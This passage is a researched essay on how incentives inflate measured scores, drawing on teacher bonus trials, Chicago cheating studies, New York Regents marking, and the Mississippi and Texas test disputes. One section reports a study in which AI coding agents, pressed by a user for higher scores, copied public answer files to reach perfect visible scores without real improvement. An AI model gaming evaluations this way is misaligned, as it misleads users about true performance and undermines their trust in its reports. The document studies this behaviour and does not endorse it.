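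Shared bonuses worked less well. After two years, pupils in those schools were 0.15 standard deviations ahead, compared with 0.28 under individual bonuses. For pupils who had spent five years under shared bonuses, the gain was no longer clearly different from zero. After the first year, these schools did better on repeated questions but not on new ones.

### Why the two trials differed

Glewwe and colleagues compared their results with an early report of the Indian trial and could not tell whether the countries, the measurements or the reward schemes explained the difference. The later Indian results help in assessing the role of the reward schemes, because a lottery decided whether teachers were offered individual or shared bonuses. Teachers in the Kenyan schools also shared their prizes. A teacher who works harder for a shared reward does all the extra work, but colleagues receive much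 of the benefit. Indian schools had about three teachers each, whereas a typical Kenyan school had twelve, about half of them in the grades that counted, so a Kenyan teacher's own work probably had less effect on the reward.

The Kenyan reward was also smaller. Fewer than half of the schools could win, so a teacher's expected prize was roughly 15% of a month's pay, compared with 36% in India. Kenyan schools also had an easier way to raise the average. Persuading an absent pupil to sit the exams and score the usual 38 raised that pupil's score by about 25 marks. In the second year of the Indian scheme, bringing in a pupil who had made no progress avoided a loss of only 5 points.

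Test design probably also mattered, but no experiment varied it at random. Kenyan teachers were preparing pupils for multiple-choice exams modelled on a national exam, and had books of old questions to practise from. An outside firm wrote the Indian tests, and most questions were not multiple choice, so old questions were less useful and teaching the skill itself was a more reliable way to earn the bonus. Glewwe and colleagues suggested that exam technique might still have carried over to the unrewarded Indian tests, some of which used multiple choice. Gains in mathematics and language were similar on other kinds of question, so this is less likely to be the main explanation.

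Duration is a weaker explanation for the original difference between the Kenyan and Indian results. The Kenyan programme was explicitly temporary, and teachers might have invested more in long-term learning if they had expected it to last. But Indian pupils were 0.15 standard deviations ahead after one year, when their teachers had heard only that the bonuses were likely to continue.

Teachers in both places were often absent and hard to dismiss, so weak existing incentives cannot explain the contrast either, though they may help explain why rewards raised scores in both. Muralidharan and Sundararaman note that two American experiments with teacher bonuses, in New York and Tennessee, found no effect on pupils' learning.

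### When people mistake the measure for the goal

The multitask model assumes that teachers know the difference between raising a score and improving learning. But a teacher who drills old questions may have come to believe that doing well on the exam is the same as knowing the subject. *Lost in Translation* (Choi, Hecht and Tayler, 2012) studied this kind of confusion, called *surrogation*. For example, a manager whose job is to keep customers satisfied may start to treat the score on a customer survey as satisfaction itself.

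The researchers expected surrogation, or treating a measure as if it were the goal itself, because people often replace a hard question with an easier one without noticing. It is hard to judge whether customers are satisfied, for example, but easy to look up the latest survey score. In two experiments, people were most prone to surrogation when their pay depended on a single measure of a strategy. Paying them on several measures of the same strategy reduced it. One plausible reason is that two measures of satisfaction will sometimes disagree, reminding managers that neither is the real goal.

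*Surrogation* reports a later experiment in which managers treated a measure as the goal merely because it was there, even without pay tied to it. Removing a bonus but still displaying the score may therefore leave part of the problem in place. Bentley (2019), in *Decreasing Operational Distortion and Surrogation Through Narrative Reporting*, found another partial remedy. People paid on an imperfect measure distorted their decisions less, and showed less surrogation, when they could explain those decisions in words, even though nobody could verify the explanations.

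These experiments tested business decisions, and it is uncertain how well their results apply to teachers who see their pupils every day or engineers who use their own products. The school trials also can't show how common surrogation was among teachers, because a teacher who mistakes the score for learning might give the same practice test as one who knows the difference but wants the reward.

### Coding agents with the answers in reach

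A *coding agent* is an AI language model that can read and edit files and run programs. *Chasing the Public Score* (Chen, Lau and colleagues, April 2026) reports an experiment on what such agents do when a user keeps demanding a higher score. The agents had to build programs that learn from examples to make predictions, such as which passengers survived the Titanic or which disease a leaf has.

Each task had three sets of data. The agent could train its program on the first. The second, which was public, determined the score the user saw, and its correct answers were in a file the agent could open. The third was private and served as a second test. An agent that copied the public answers would get a perfect public score without improving its predictions for the private set.

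An automated user reported the public score after each round of work and asked for a better one, for up to 30 rounds. In a small pilot with two models and a census dataset, all ten runs reached 100% accuracy on the public set, while accuracy on the private set stayed near 81%.

The main experiment ran each of 13 models three times on each of 34 tasks, for 1,326 runs in all. Chen and colleagues counted 403 runs, about 30%, in which the agent exploited the public answers at least once. (Their conclusion gives 462, but the rates they report for each family of models fit the lower number.) Exploitation occurred in every task and with 12 of the 13 models. Agents usually copied the answers into their predictions or used them as extra training examples. Models that did better on the private sets tended to exploit the public answers more often.

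The effect on the private score varied greatly. In a task of finding characters in old Japanese documents, Claude Opus 4.6 used the public answers as its predictions and scored 1.00 on the public set and 0.00 on the private one. In a Russian text task, Claude Sonnet 4.6 also copied the answers for a perfect public score, but still scored 0.97 on the private set. When the instructions forbade copying, it scored 0.97 on both, so copying had raised its public score by only 0.03.

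All 1,326 runs used the same insistent tone, so they show how often exploitation happened under pressure but not whether pressure caused it. A smaller test varied the tone. The same four agents worked on the same three tasks in each version, which made the versions comparable without random assignment. Each agent attempted each task only once per version, giving 12 runs per version.

| User's tone | Runs with an exploit by round 5 | Average round of first exploit | Rank on the private set (1 is best) |
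|---|---|---|---|
| Mild and polite | 3 of 12 | 19.67 | 0.92 |
| Firm | 7 of 12 | 8.17 | 0.44 |
| Insistent | 9 of 12 | 4.08 | 0.33 |
| Abusive | 5 of 12 | 12.17 | 0.31 |

When the wording went from mild to insistent, exploitation came much earlier and performance on the private set fell. With abusive wording, exploitation came later than with insistent wording but still earlier than with mild wording. Each row has only 12 runs, so two or three of them could change the results considerably.

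Another test used the same agents and tasks but varied the instructions. Under the usual instructions, agents exploited the answers in all 12 runs. When the instructions described the public set as a held-out test, which is not for training or tuning, they did so in 9. An explicit ban on using the answers for training, tuning or prediction reduced this to 1 run, or 8.3%. The fall is too large to be luck, but the result under the ban is compatible with a true rate anywhere from nearly zero to about 38%.

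The usual instructions told agents to concentrate on improving the score and that the public file contained the answers, but did not explicitly prohibit using those answers. Many of the 403 runs therefore look more like coaching than manipulation. Either one misleads a user who sees only a perfect score, but banning the use of the answers was an easy remedy.

GPT-5.4, which was also one of the models under test, did most of the judging. It read the agents' code and decided whether it exploited the answers. People labelled a random sample of 216 rounds, and GPT-5.4 agreed with their majority label in 92% of the 214 rounds compared. It missed 15 exploits and wrongly reported 2, so its count is more likely to be too low than too high. OpenAI and Anthropic have released newer models since April 2026, and the rates for those may be quite different.

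### Time, rivals and larger stakes

People have little time to adapt to a target in thirty rounds of work, or even in five years of primary school. Over decades, publishers can build a business on exam preparation, and a reward can change who chooses to teach. Glewwe and colleagues thought a permanent scheme might attract better teachers in some countries, though probably not in Kenya, where qualified people were already waiting for teaching jobs.

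Competition is also hard to study by random assignment, because the group without the reward has to carry on as before, whereas rivals in a market respond to each other. Intel defended its eqntott optimisation partly by saying that other vendors used it too. An experiment that gave one vendor a reason to tune its compiler would miss the pressure this put on the others. A similar problem arises in schools when exam marks decide who gets a limited number of places. If coaching wins one pupil a place in secondary school, another pupil loses it, but a comparison of average marks shows only the first pupil's gain.

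The stakes were modest, too. Kenyan teachers whose pupils did badly missed the chance of a suit or a tea set, and Indian teachers missed a bonus. Neither scheme threatened to close a school. In the multitask model, a reward that does good at one level can do harm at a higher one, so even the Indian results do not show that much larger bonuses would be safe. Researchers cannot close schools or take away a chip company's sales at random, so evidence about stakes that large has to come from what people did when they faced them.

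## School records: cheating, exclusions and attention to borderline pupils

In 1996, Chicago's public schools attached high stakes to a test that parents and teachers had mostly used to see how a child was getting on. The district put a school on probation if fewer than 15% of its pupils reached the national norm in reading. If the school did not improve, the district could close it and dismiss or reassign the whole staff. Pupils in grades 3, 6 and 8 now needed minimum scores in reading and mathematics to move up a grade. The district did not assign these rules at random, but it had records of each pupil's answer to every question from before and after the change.

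In *Rotten Apples* (2003), the economists Jacob and Levitt searched these records for cheating by teachers and administrators. They had the test answers of pupils in grades 3 to 7 from 1993 to 2000, which covered more than 40,000 classes, counting each year separately. Staff had plenty of opportunity to cheat. Copies of the multiple-choice test arrived at schools a week or two early. After the test, teachers or administrators "cleaned" the answer sheets by erasing stray marks and darkening faint ones.

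### Gains that disappear and answers that match

Altering an answer sheet raises a pupil's score without teaching the pupil anything. A class whose teacher cheats should therefore make an unusually large gain that year and an unusually small one, or a loss, the year after. Jacob and Levitt ranked each class's average gain from 0 to 1 against all other classes in the same subject, grade and year. They then followed the same pupils into the next year and calculated

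$$\text{index}=(\text{gain rank this year})^2+(1-\text{gain rank next year})^2$$

A class at the 98th percentile one year and the 5th the next has an index of $0.98^2+0.95^2\approx1.86$, close to the maximum of 2. A class at the 50th percentile in both years has an index of 0.5. An excellent teacher's class might also reach the 98th percentile, but its pupils keep much of what they learned. If their next gain is average, the index is only 1.21.

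Large swings also happen by chance, so Jacob and Levitt built a second index from the answers themselves. They predicted how likely each pupil was to choose each answer, given the pupil's other scores and background, and looked for four oddities:

- a block of identical answers to consecutive questions that was very unlikely to arise by chance
- answers that were unusually similar across the whole test
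- answers that were extremely similar on a few questions but not on the rest
- pupils who got hard questions right and easy ones wrong, compared with others who had the same total score

Fifteen weak pupils stand out if they all give the same correct answers to the last five questions. It is unremarkable for ten bright pupils to all get the first five right, because early questions are usually easy.

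Neither index proves that a particular class cheated, so Jacob and Levitt estimated the number of cheating classes from the relationship between the two. Over most of the range, classes with more similar answers were only slightly more likely to have a large swing in scores. Among the classes with the most suspicious answers, large swings suddenly became much more common. They extended the trend from the ordinary classes and counted how many more classes had large swings than it predicted. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 1,000 classes have very suspicious answers and the trend predicts large swings in 60 of them. If 160 have large swings, the estimate is 100 cheating classes.

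Jacob and Levitt estimated that cheating occurred in 1.1% to 2.1% of classes on a given reading or mathematics test, depending on how extreme a class had to be to count. Their estimates for cheating on at least one of the four tests ranged from 3.4% to 5.6%, which they summarised as a minimum of 4–5% of classes a year. They found no cheating when they applied the method to imaginary classes of randomly grouped pupils. When they simulated a good teacher who helped half the class answer six more questions correctly, the method wrongly flagged the class only 2% of the time.

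### Why the estimate is a lower bound

Jacob and Levitt also altered answers themselves to see how much cheating their method would catch.

| Simulated cheating | Caught if the answers are consecutive | Caught if the answers are scattered |
|---|---|---|
| 3 answers for a quarter of the class | 4% | 2% |
| 6 answers for half the class | Less than 60% | 34% |

Scores vary so much from year to year that a moderate boost from cheating often does not look unusual, especially in a class that would otherwise have done badly. Cheating by the next year's teacher can also hide the expected drop in scores.

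Subtler help, such as allowing extra time, leaves even less evidence because it does not create odd blocks of answers. Jacob and Levitt also chose not to count as cheating a practice that seemed common. In many classes, almost every answer sheet ended in a long run of the same letter, as though somebody had filled in the blanks. The test had no penalty for guessing, so a teacher could say they had advised pupils to do this well before the test.

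This method does not detect teachers who honestly shift teaching time towards tested topics, because their pupils actually know the material they have practised. Jacob and Levitt found that the matching answers in suspected classes were no more likely to involve the same skill than those in other classes, so an emphasis on one topic does not explain them. Their estimate therefore covers only one kind of manipulation, and measuring score inflation from coaching requires a second test.

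### The 1996 rules and a controlled retest

Cheating increased after 1996 in the classes where the new rules mattered most. In classes whose earlier scores were one standard deviation below average, one policy raised the share suspected of cheating on a given test by 0.43 percentage points and the other by 0.65, compared with an overall rate of 1.1%. (According to the paper's text, the larger increase came from the promotion rule, but its regression table implies that it came from probation.) Classes one standard deviation above average showed no significant change, which makes a citywide cause, such as laxer security, less likely. The district did not dismiss the staff of any elementary school on probation during these years, so the threat of dismissal seems to have been enough to encourage cheating.

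In 2002, Arne Duncan, who ran Chicago's schools, invited Jacob and Levitt to choose classes for the district's annual retests. *Catching Cheating Teachers* (Jacob and Levitt, 2002) reports that specially trained staff gave 117 classes another version of the test three to four weeks after the original and guarded the answer sheets closely. Jacob and Levitt chose four classes because of anonymous tips. They chose the others by answer patterns and gains since 2001, because the next year's scores did not exist yet. The table gives the results for these other classes in the district's units, of which a typical pupil gains about 15 a year.

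| Classes | Reading: gain on first test | Reading: change on retest | Mathematics: gain on first test | Mathematics: change on retest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suspicious answers and large gains | 28.8 | −16.2 | 30.0 | −10.7 |
| Suspicious answers without large gains | 16.6 | −8.8 | 17.3 | −10.5 |
| Large gains with normal answers | 20.6 | +0.5 | 28.8 | −3.3 |
| Chosen at random (subjects combined) | 14.5 | −2.3 | 14.5 | −2.3 |

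On the retest, the most suspicious classes lost more than a year's progress in reading. Their remaining gain of 12.6 points was slightly below the district average. Proctors told pupils that the retest would not affect them, so some may have tried less hard, but pupils in the other classes were told the same thing, and those classes lost little or nothing. In mathematics, the most suspicious classes kept a gain of 19.3 points, which was still above average, probably because classes were chosen partly for their large gains and some had really improved.

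The retest confirmed that the method could separate false gains from real ones, but it could not confirm the 4–5% estimate, because a random sample of 24 classes would include only about one that cheated if the rate were 5%. The results also suggest that this kind of cheating had little effect on the city's average. If 2% of classes cheated on a test and each gained 16 points, the average would rise by about 0.3 points. Five times as much cheating would raise it by only 1.6 points.

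The district opened investigations into 29 classes. It later fired six teachers and reprimanded three principals, according to the Chicago Maroon, the University of Chicago's student newspaper. Jacob and Levitt knew of only one case in the previous decade in which cheating on this test had led to disciplinary action.

### Pupils near the line

Jacob and Levitt found that teachers who cheated in Chicago were most likely to do so for pupils who had ranked between the 25th and 50th national percentiles the year before. A school's probation depended on how many pupils reached the national norm, and a few extra correct answers could lift these pupils over it.

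Teachers can also direct honest effort towards pupils near a pass mark, as the theory of rewards predicts. *Left Behind by Design* (Neal and Schanzenbach, 2010) studied Chicago schools after the 1996 reforms and after the No Child Left Behind Act, a federal law that judged schools by how many pupils reached a set standard. Both times, reading and mathematics scores rose noticeably for pupils in the middle of the range but not for the weakest. The standard was stricter in some grades and years than in others, and the results suggest that teachers shifted their attention towards pupils near whichever standard applied.

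The pupils in the middle may well have learned more, so their gains may be real. The weakest pupils may have done no worse than before. But a rising pass rate makes the whole school appear to be improving when some of its pupils are not. In Andhra Pradesh, where bonuses rewarded the average gain, pupils gained whatever their starting scores. Test records show which pupils gained, but researchers have to use interviews to learn how teachers divided their time.

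### New York's near misses

A pass mark can also influence the people who mark the exam. New York's Regents Examinations cover the main high-school subjects. For most of the 2000s, pupils needed at least 55 out of 100 in five core subjects for the lowest diploma and 65 for a more prestigious one. Teachers at the pupils' own schools marked the papers, including the essays. *The Causes and Consequences of Test Score Manipulation* (Dee, Dobbie and colleagues, 2019) examined 1.6 million core exams that New York City pupils took between 2004 and 2010.

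In a large group of pupils, the number at each score should change gradually from one score to the next. In New York, too few pupils scored just below 55 and 65, and too many scored at or just above those marks. Dee and colleagues fitted a smooth curve to the scores further from those marks and used it to predict how many pupils should have scored near each one. If the curve predicts 1,000 papers just below 65 and only 560 are there, teachers have probably raised 440. Dee and colleagues estimated that teachers had inflated about 44% of the scores near enough to the marks to be worth raising, or nearly 6% of all exams.

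Markers could easily raise a score. One more point for an essay usually added about four points to the final English score, enough to turn a 63 into a 67. The state also required mathematics and science papers that scored 60 to 64 to be marked again. This could correct honest mistakes, but a paper that received 65 when it deserved 64 was not rechecked. In mathematics and science, the surplus was almost entirely at exactly 55 and 65, a sign that markers were aiming for the pass marks.

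The records do not support the idea that pressure on schools caused the inflation, even though both the state and the city rated schools partly on these exams. Teachers inflated 60% of the near misses in 2001 and 2002, before either rating system existed, and 42% from 2008 to 2010. Schools that the city graded D or F inflated 43%, and schools that it graded A or B inflated 42%. In a randomised experiment that tied staff bonuses partly to Regents results, schools that could earn bonuses inflated 41%, and the others inflated 44%.

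Dee and colleagues concluded that teachers mostly wanted to spare pupils the consequences of narrowly failing, and that the practice was more common in some schools than others. A score just below the pass mark had a 24% chance of being inflated at a school near the bottom of the range and a 56% chance at one near the top. The method detects only extra generosity around a pass mark, so it can't identify a teacher who marks every paper too kindly, because the distribution of scores stays smooth.

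The practice ended in stages after the Wall Street Journal exposed it in February 2011. That May, the state barred schools from re-marking a paper because of its score. In 2012, the city tried central marking at some schools, with teachers from other schools grading the papers. It extended this to all schools by June 2013.

| June exams | Near misses inflated: schools in the 2012 trial | Near misses inflated: other schools |
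|---|---|---|
| 2010, before the reforms | 73.2% | 62.4% |
| 2011, after the ban on second marking | 17.2% | 13.0% |
| 2012, with central marking in trial schools only | 0.4% | 12.3% |
| 2013, with central marking everywhere | None detected | None detected |

The ban removed most of the inflation, and central marking removed the rest. No school tried central marking without the ban, so it is unclear whether central marking alone would have been enough.

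Dee and colleagues also used the reforms to estimate how a false pass affected pupils, by comparing changes in outcomes for pupils near the 65 mark with changes for pupils with higher scores. A false pass raised a pupil's chance of graduating by about 17 percentage points but lowered the chance of meeting the exam requirements for an advanced diploma by about 10. Pupils who failed had to study the material again, and many learned it. After the reforms, the share of pupils near the mark who passed at the first attempt fell by 27 percentage points, but the share who passed within two years fell by only 11. About 60% of the pupils who no longer received a false pass therefore earned a pass later.

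England had a similar one-sided check on its tests for children finishing primary school, even though outside markers graded them. IZA World of Labor's *How manipulating test scores affects school accountability and student achievement* explains that until 2007, markers looked again at papers up to three points below a threshold but not at those just above it. In the 2007 language test, the share of pupils just above the highest threshold was about three percentage points larger than expected from the surrounding scores. In 2008, after officials abolished the check, the excess was less than one percentage point.

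### Pupils who do not count

Schools can also raise their average score by excluding weak pupils from it, and some American schools could do this by placing those pupils in special education. In *Accountability, Ability and Disability*, Figlio and Getzler (2002) studied the effects of a new state test that Florida introduced in 1996. Their records covered up to 4.1 million pupils in six large counties, according to NBER's *How School Administrators Cheat the Accountability Rules*. They followed the same pupils over time, which helped to separate changes in classification from changes in who attended a school. After testing began, schools became significantly more likely to reclassify poor and low-scoring pupils into disability categories whose scores did not count.

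The reclassification was concentrated in low-income schools close to failing the state's standard. This pattern fits an attempt to protect the schools' ratings better than it fits teachers noticing real disabilities because of more testing. The records cannot show whether a particular child needed special education.

In Texas, schools with better results did something similar. Education Next's *When Does Accountability Work?* reports that schools trying to earn a favourable rating responded mainly by exempting low-scoring pupils. Julie Cullen and Randall Reback, whose work Dee and colleagues cite, also found that Texas schools changed which pupils took the test. *Accountability Texas-style* (2012) attributes other exclusions to language exemptions and missing scores. At high schools, tenth-grade scores rose as more ninth-graders repeated the year or disappeared from school.

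Counting every pupil's score removes the reward for excluding pupils, but it may make other tactics more attractive. In Chicago, cheating was about 20% more likely in classes where an extra 10% of pupils counted towards the official results. This is only a correlation, but within cheating classes, teachers were also less likely to alter the answers of pupils whose scores did not count.

### The dispute over Mississippi

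A current dispute about Mississippi centres on whether holding pupils back is also a form of selection. In 2013, the state passed a law requiring schools to hold back third-graders who failed a reading test. The Los Angeles Times' *How Mississippi gamed its national reading test scores to produce ‘miracle’ gains* (2023) notes that the law also provided summer reading camps and intensive teaching for these pupils, and that new teachers had to show they knew how to teach reading. Mississippi later climbed from 49th to ninth among the states in fourth-grade reading on the National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP), a federal test given to a sample of pupils.

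In *On education miracles in general (and those in Mississippi in particular)*, Wainer, Grabovsky and Robinson (2026) attribute most of Mississippi's improvement to holding pupils back, which keeps the weakest readers out of fourth grade when NAEP tests it. Critics of the state's claims also cite Westall and Cummings's comparison of state reading laws. According to the National Education Policy Center (NEPC), that study found that retention was the deciding factor in higher scores.

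The Argument's *A lot of people are way too eager* defends the gains. *Childhood and Education 17* calls the critics' method invalid and notes that their article ranked Mississippi last in fourth-grade mathematics when it was 16th. The error does not affect the reading results, but it is a reason to check the article's other claims.

Suppose a retention policy holds back the weakest tenth of each year group before fourth grade, and these pupils would have scored 30 points below their group's average in that grade. In the first year, their absence raises the fourth-grade average by about 3.3 points. A year later, they enter fourth grade while the weakest tenth of the next group stays behind. From then on, the average is higher only because of what retained pupils gain in the extra year. They make up a tenth of the grade, so if each gains 15 points, the average is 1.5 points higher. For a lasting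 rise of 10 points, each would have to gain 100.

The missing pupils can therefore explain a sudden jump much better than they can explain a large, lasting improvement. The critics are still partly right, because pupils who repeat third grade are a year older and have had an extra year of school when they take the fourth-grade test. The resulting gain in fourth-grade reading is real, but it does not show that Mississippi teaches more in the same number of years.

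NEPC's review *Inside the Mississippi Marathon* accepts that the state's NAEP results have improved, but attributes part of its gain on other states to a national decline. It also argues that commentators have overlooked how much test preparation takes place in third grade. Older pupils have made less progress. In eighth-grade reading, Mississippi rose only from 50th in 2013 to 41st in 2024, according to the political commentary site Liberty Nation. Most of the 2024 eighth-graders were in third grade around 2019, well after the law took effect, so either their early advantage faded or other states' pupils caught up later.

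Evidence from Michigan suggests why the effect of retention is hard to separate from that of better teaching. Ford School's *Jacob and Weiland raise concerns about potential bias traditional retention studies* summarises research on a state law that made third-graders repeat the year if they were more than one grade level behind. The law also required extra help for these children, even if a school promoted them. A year later, children just below the cut-off had made modest but useful gains compared with those just above it. Reading improved even in districts that held nobody back, so some of the benefit must have come from the extra help. Mississippi introduced retention and extra teaching together, so some of the benefit there could also have come from the teaching.

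Several other states, including Indiana and Ohio, are adopting similar policies, according to Skeptic's *The Mississippi Miracle*. A higher fourth-grade average does not show whether repeating the year is good for the pupils who do it. Earlier studies found that pupils scored higher on tests after repeating a year. But a new study found lasting harm to pupils held back in third grade, according to a report by the news site Chalkbeat that Ravitch (2026) relays in *Retaining Third Grade Students Has Long Term Negative Effects*.

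## Second tests and later earnings: how much of the school gains was real

The argument over Mississippi is about NAEP scores because NAEP is a good second test. States judge schools by their own exams, so no teacher loses a bonus and no school closes over a poor NAEP result.

NAEP is also hard to prepare for. Klein, Hamilton and colleagues (2000) explain in *What Do Test Scores in Texas Tell Us?* that each pupil answers only a sample of the questions, so the whole test covers far more of a subject than one child could answer in a sitting. Trained administrators run it instead of class teachers, and it produces no scores for individual pupils or schools. But it covers only a few grades, and not every year. Ho and Polikoff describe it as "low-stakes, but not no-stakes", and a state that advertises its national rank has a reason to care about the result. NAEP scores can also depend on which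 pupils take the test, as critics of Mississippi's gains argue.

Comparing pass rates on the two tests can mislead, because the change in a pass rate depends on where the pass mark is set. Suppose every pupil improves by 0.2 standard deviations on both tests. If the state's pass mark is at the old average, its pass rate rises from 50% to 58%. If the national mark is 1.5 standard deviations above the average, the national rate rises only from 7% to 10%. The state gain then looks inflated, though pupils improved equally on both. In *Nonparametric Comparisons of High-Stakes and Low-Stakes Trends*, Thiessen, Magda and Ho (2008) warned that many comparisons of state and NAEP results had this kind of flaw, and they proposed a method that does not depend on the pass mark or the score scale. Klein and colleagues avoided the pass-mark problem by converting gains to standard deviations.

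### A district that went back to its old test

A large, poor American city district last used one commercial multiple-choice test in 1986, then switched to another. The district published each school's results, and teachers felt pressure to raise them. Four years later, Koretz, Linn and colleagues gave the old test again to 840 third-graders in 36 schools for *The Effects of High-Stakes Testing On Achievement* (1991).

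The scores are grade equivalents, meaning the school year and month at which an average pupil would do as well. The district tested in spring, so an average third-grader would score 3.7, for the seventh month of third grade. The table gives the result for the median school.

| Test | Mathematics | Reading |
|---|---|---|
| Old test in 1986, official result | 4.25 | 3.8 |
| New test in 1987, official result | 3.7 | 3.0 |
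| New test in 1990, official result | 4.3 | 3.1 |
| Old test in 1990, given by the researchers | 3.8 | 3.4 |

The official mathematics results dipped when the test changed and then fully recovered. But on the old test, third-graders in 1990 were about four months behind those of 1986. The publisher had also set the old test's norms seven years earlier than the new test's, when the national average was easier to beat. With newer norms, the 1990 result on the old test falls to 3.7, six months below the official score.

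The reading results are less clear. Reading scores on the old test also fell by four months, but scores on the new one never recovered, and by 1990 the median school did about equally well on both. Preparation for the old test may have inflated the 1986 reading score, while teachers had found no comparable way to raise scores on the new one.

About 750 pupils took both tests in 1990. In mathematics, the median pupil was at the 67th national percentile on the official test and the 51st on the old one, a gap of roughly 0.4 standard deviations if scores follow a bell curve. Some schools had much larger gaps. Five of the 36 schools scored at least a year lower on the old test, and one scored more than three years lower, although the official test's scale exaggerated differences among the highest scores.

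Koretz and colleagues also wrote a test that matched the official one in content but used other kinds of question, such as open-ended ones. The new questions might have been harder, so the researchers first gave both tests in two other districts and adjusted for the difference. Pupils in the original district still scored lower on the new test than on the official one, by 15 percentile points in mathematics and 7 in reading. Changes in the pupil population do not explain the decline on the old test, because the share of minority pupils in the average school had hardly changed.

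### Kentucky and Texas

Kentucky introduced a state exam called KIRIS in the early 1990s. From 1992 to 1994, fourth-grade reading scores rose sharply on KIRIS but fell slightly on NAEP, a national test. Koretz told Education Week that the national results showed "the gains in the state test were bogus". He and his colleague Sheila Barron put the state gain at about three quarters of a standard deviation. Klein and colleagues cite an effect of about a quarter of a standard deviation for teaching pupils in small classes in Tennessee, so real learning on the scale of the KIRIS gain in two years would have been extraordinary. By 1998, Education Week reported, reviewers of KIRIS were "uncomfortable giving schools rewards and sanctions" unless the state first made changes.

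The better-documented case is Texas, where pupils had to pass the state exam, TAAS, to graduate. The results also counted in evaluations of teachers and principals, and sometimes in their pay. Scores rose so fast in the 1990s that people spoke of a "Texas miracle".

Klein and colleagues compared fourth-graders in 1994 with fourth-graders in 1998. White pupils' reading scores rose by 0.31 standard deviations on TAAS and 0.13 on NAEP, so

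$$\text{inflation}=0.31-0.13=0.18$$

and 42% of the gain transferred. Black and Hispanic pupils gained more on TAAS, up to 0.49. Pupils of colour as a group gained only 0.15 on NAEP, which leaves about 0.34 of the largest gain unconfirmed. On TAAS, the typical pupil in the group with the largest gain now stood above 69% of the group's 1994 pupils, but the NAEP gain would put a typical pupil of colour above only 56%.

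Even the gains that also appeared on the second test may not have been due to the state's policy, because reading scores rose across the country. White pupils in Texas improved by 0.08 more than white pupils nationally, and pupils of colour in Texas did no better than those elsewhere.

The two tests also showed different gaps between black and white pupils. In 1998, the average black fourth-grader in Texas scored a standard deviation below the average white fourth-grader in reading on NAEP, and the gap had widened slightly. On TAAS, the gap was about half as large and shrinking. Some pupils had reached the top of the TAAS scale, which makes the gap look smaller. But this ceiling cannot explain the large overall gains, because pupils who already have top marks cannot raise their scores.

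Results were better in fourth-grade mathematics, where NAEP scores in Texas rose by 0.25 to 0.43 standard deviations from 1992 to 1996, well above the national trend. TAAS scores rose much more between 1994 and 1998, so part of the TAAS gain still looks inflated, but the size of the inflation is uncertain because the two gains cover different years.

Shortly before Klein and colleagues published, another team at the same research organisation, RAND, had praised Texas for its NAEP scores. Education Next's *RAND versus RAND* notes that Klein and colleagues' less flattering paper appeared two weeks before the 2000 presidential election, in which the state's governor was a candidate. The papers conflict less than the headlines suggested, because a state can have good schools and still have inflated scores on its own exam. The first team adjusted for pupils' backgrounds and found that Texas scored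 higher than other states, while Klein and colleagues examined whether gains on TAAS also appeared on NAEP.

Klein and colleagues had become suspicious after a smaller study. About 2,000 fifth-graders at 20 Texas schools took TAAS and, a few weeks later, three other tests of mathematics and science. Schools that did well on one of these three usually did well on the others, with correlations of 0.71 to 0.88 (1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relationship). The correlations between schools' TAAS results and their results on the other three tests ranged from −0.07 to 0.21. Among individual pupils, however, TAAS correlated moderately with the other tests.

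One explanation is that the schools prepared for TAAS to very different degrees. Pupils in the same class get the same preparation, so the stronger ones still score higher, but a school's average depends heavily on how much it drilled. Cheating by some schools would produce a similar pattern. Klein and colleagues did not choose the 20 schools to represent the state and declined to generalise from them.

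### Predictable questions

Texas released its TAAS questions after every exam and wrote new ones for the next year. The new exam closely resembled the old one in its topics, wording and diagrams, so a teacher with a few past papers could predict what the next exam would be like. Test makers have a good reason to keep exams similar, because it is hard to tell whether pupils are improving if the exam changes greatly from year to year.

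Jennifer Jennings and Jonathan Bearak studied how predictable such exams were under No Child Left Behind. They matched questions on three states' mathematics and English tests to the *standards* they covered, the official statements of what pupils should know. A few standards accounted for a large share of the marks year after year, while others were never tested. Pupils did better on questions about standards that had carried more marks in earlier years.

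This correlation is what we would expect if teachers concentrated on the standards that usually appeared on the exams. But some standards may appear often because they are central to the subject, and good teachers would spend more time on those anyway. The stronger finding is that some standards never appeared on the exams, so a school could safely ignore them.

Many officials hoped to prevent score inflation by aligning exams with the curriculum, so that teaching to the test would mean teaching the right things. But an exam can draw every question from the curriculum and still leave much of the curriculum out. If a state has 50 standards and its exam always draws on the same 20, every question is aligned, but 30 standards are never tested. Koretz (2005) therefore argued in *Alignment, High Stakes, and the Inflation of Test Scores* that alignment was worthwhile for other reasons but could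 not protect against inflation.

An exam can leave out a kind of thinking as well as a topic. *The Hazards of High-Stakes Testing*, published in Issues in Science and Technology, describes early studies in which teachers did not spend time on more advanced skills when their pupils were tested only on simple ones.

### Phelps's objection

In *The Source of Lake Wobegon*, Richard Phelps rejects the view that high stakes inflate test scores. He starts with a survey by John Cannell, a West Virginia doctor, who found in 1987 that every American state was reporting elementary-school scores above the national average. Districts typically bought these tests from publishers, gave them without outside supervision and could reuse the same questions for years. Cannell blamed cheating and lax security. Phelps agrees, and complains that the researchers who studied the subject ignored both and blamed teaching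 to the test.

Phelps also argues that the stakes were weak. In the 1980s, researchers called a test high-stakes if newspapers reported its results, and tests in 40 of the 50 states met that definition. The profession's later definition requires important and direct consequences, and only one of Cannell's tests met it. Phelps gives little weight to the 1991 study, whose researchers named neither the district nor the tests, so nobody else can check its findings. Koretz and colleagues had already explained that districts feared the political risk. One had withdrawn weeks before testing, despite a promise of secrecy.

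To test his theory, Phelps needed a measure of inflation. He took the percentage points by which a state exceeded the national midpoint on its commercial test and subtracted its lead on NAEP. Wisconsin, for example, was 20.3 points above the midpoint on the commercial test and 14 on NAEP, which leaves 6.3 points of inflation. He then compared groups of states:

| States | Average inflation, in percentage points | Number of states |
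|---|---|---|
| With some high-stakes testing | 11.4 | 13 |
| Without high-stakes testing | 8.2 | 12 |
| Lax test security | 10.6 | 12 |
| Moderate test security | 9.7 | 5 |
| Tight test security | 8.9 | 6 |
| Changed the questions regularly | 9.3 | 12 |
| Did not change the questions | 10.0 | 9 |

These figures support Phelps less than he suggests. Inflation was 1.7 points higher under lax security than under tight security, but 3.2 points higher in states with high-stakes testing than in other states. The high-stakes states also tended to have tighter security, so if security reduces inflation, the comparison probably understates the effect of stakes. But the table cannot settle the question for either side, because the groups are tiny, half the states lacked the necessary data, and Phelps notes that the difference between states with and without high stakes was not statistically significant.

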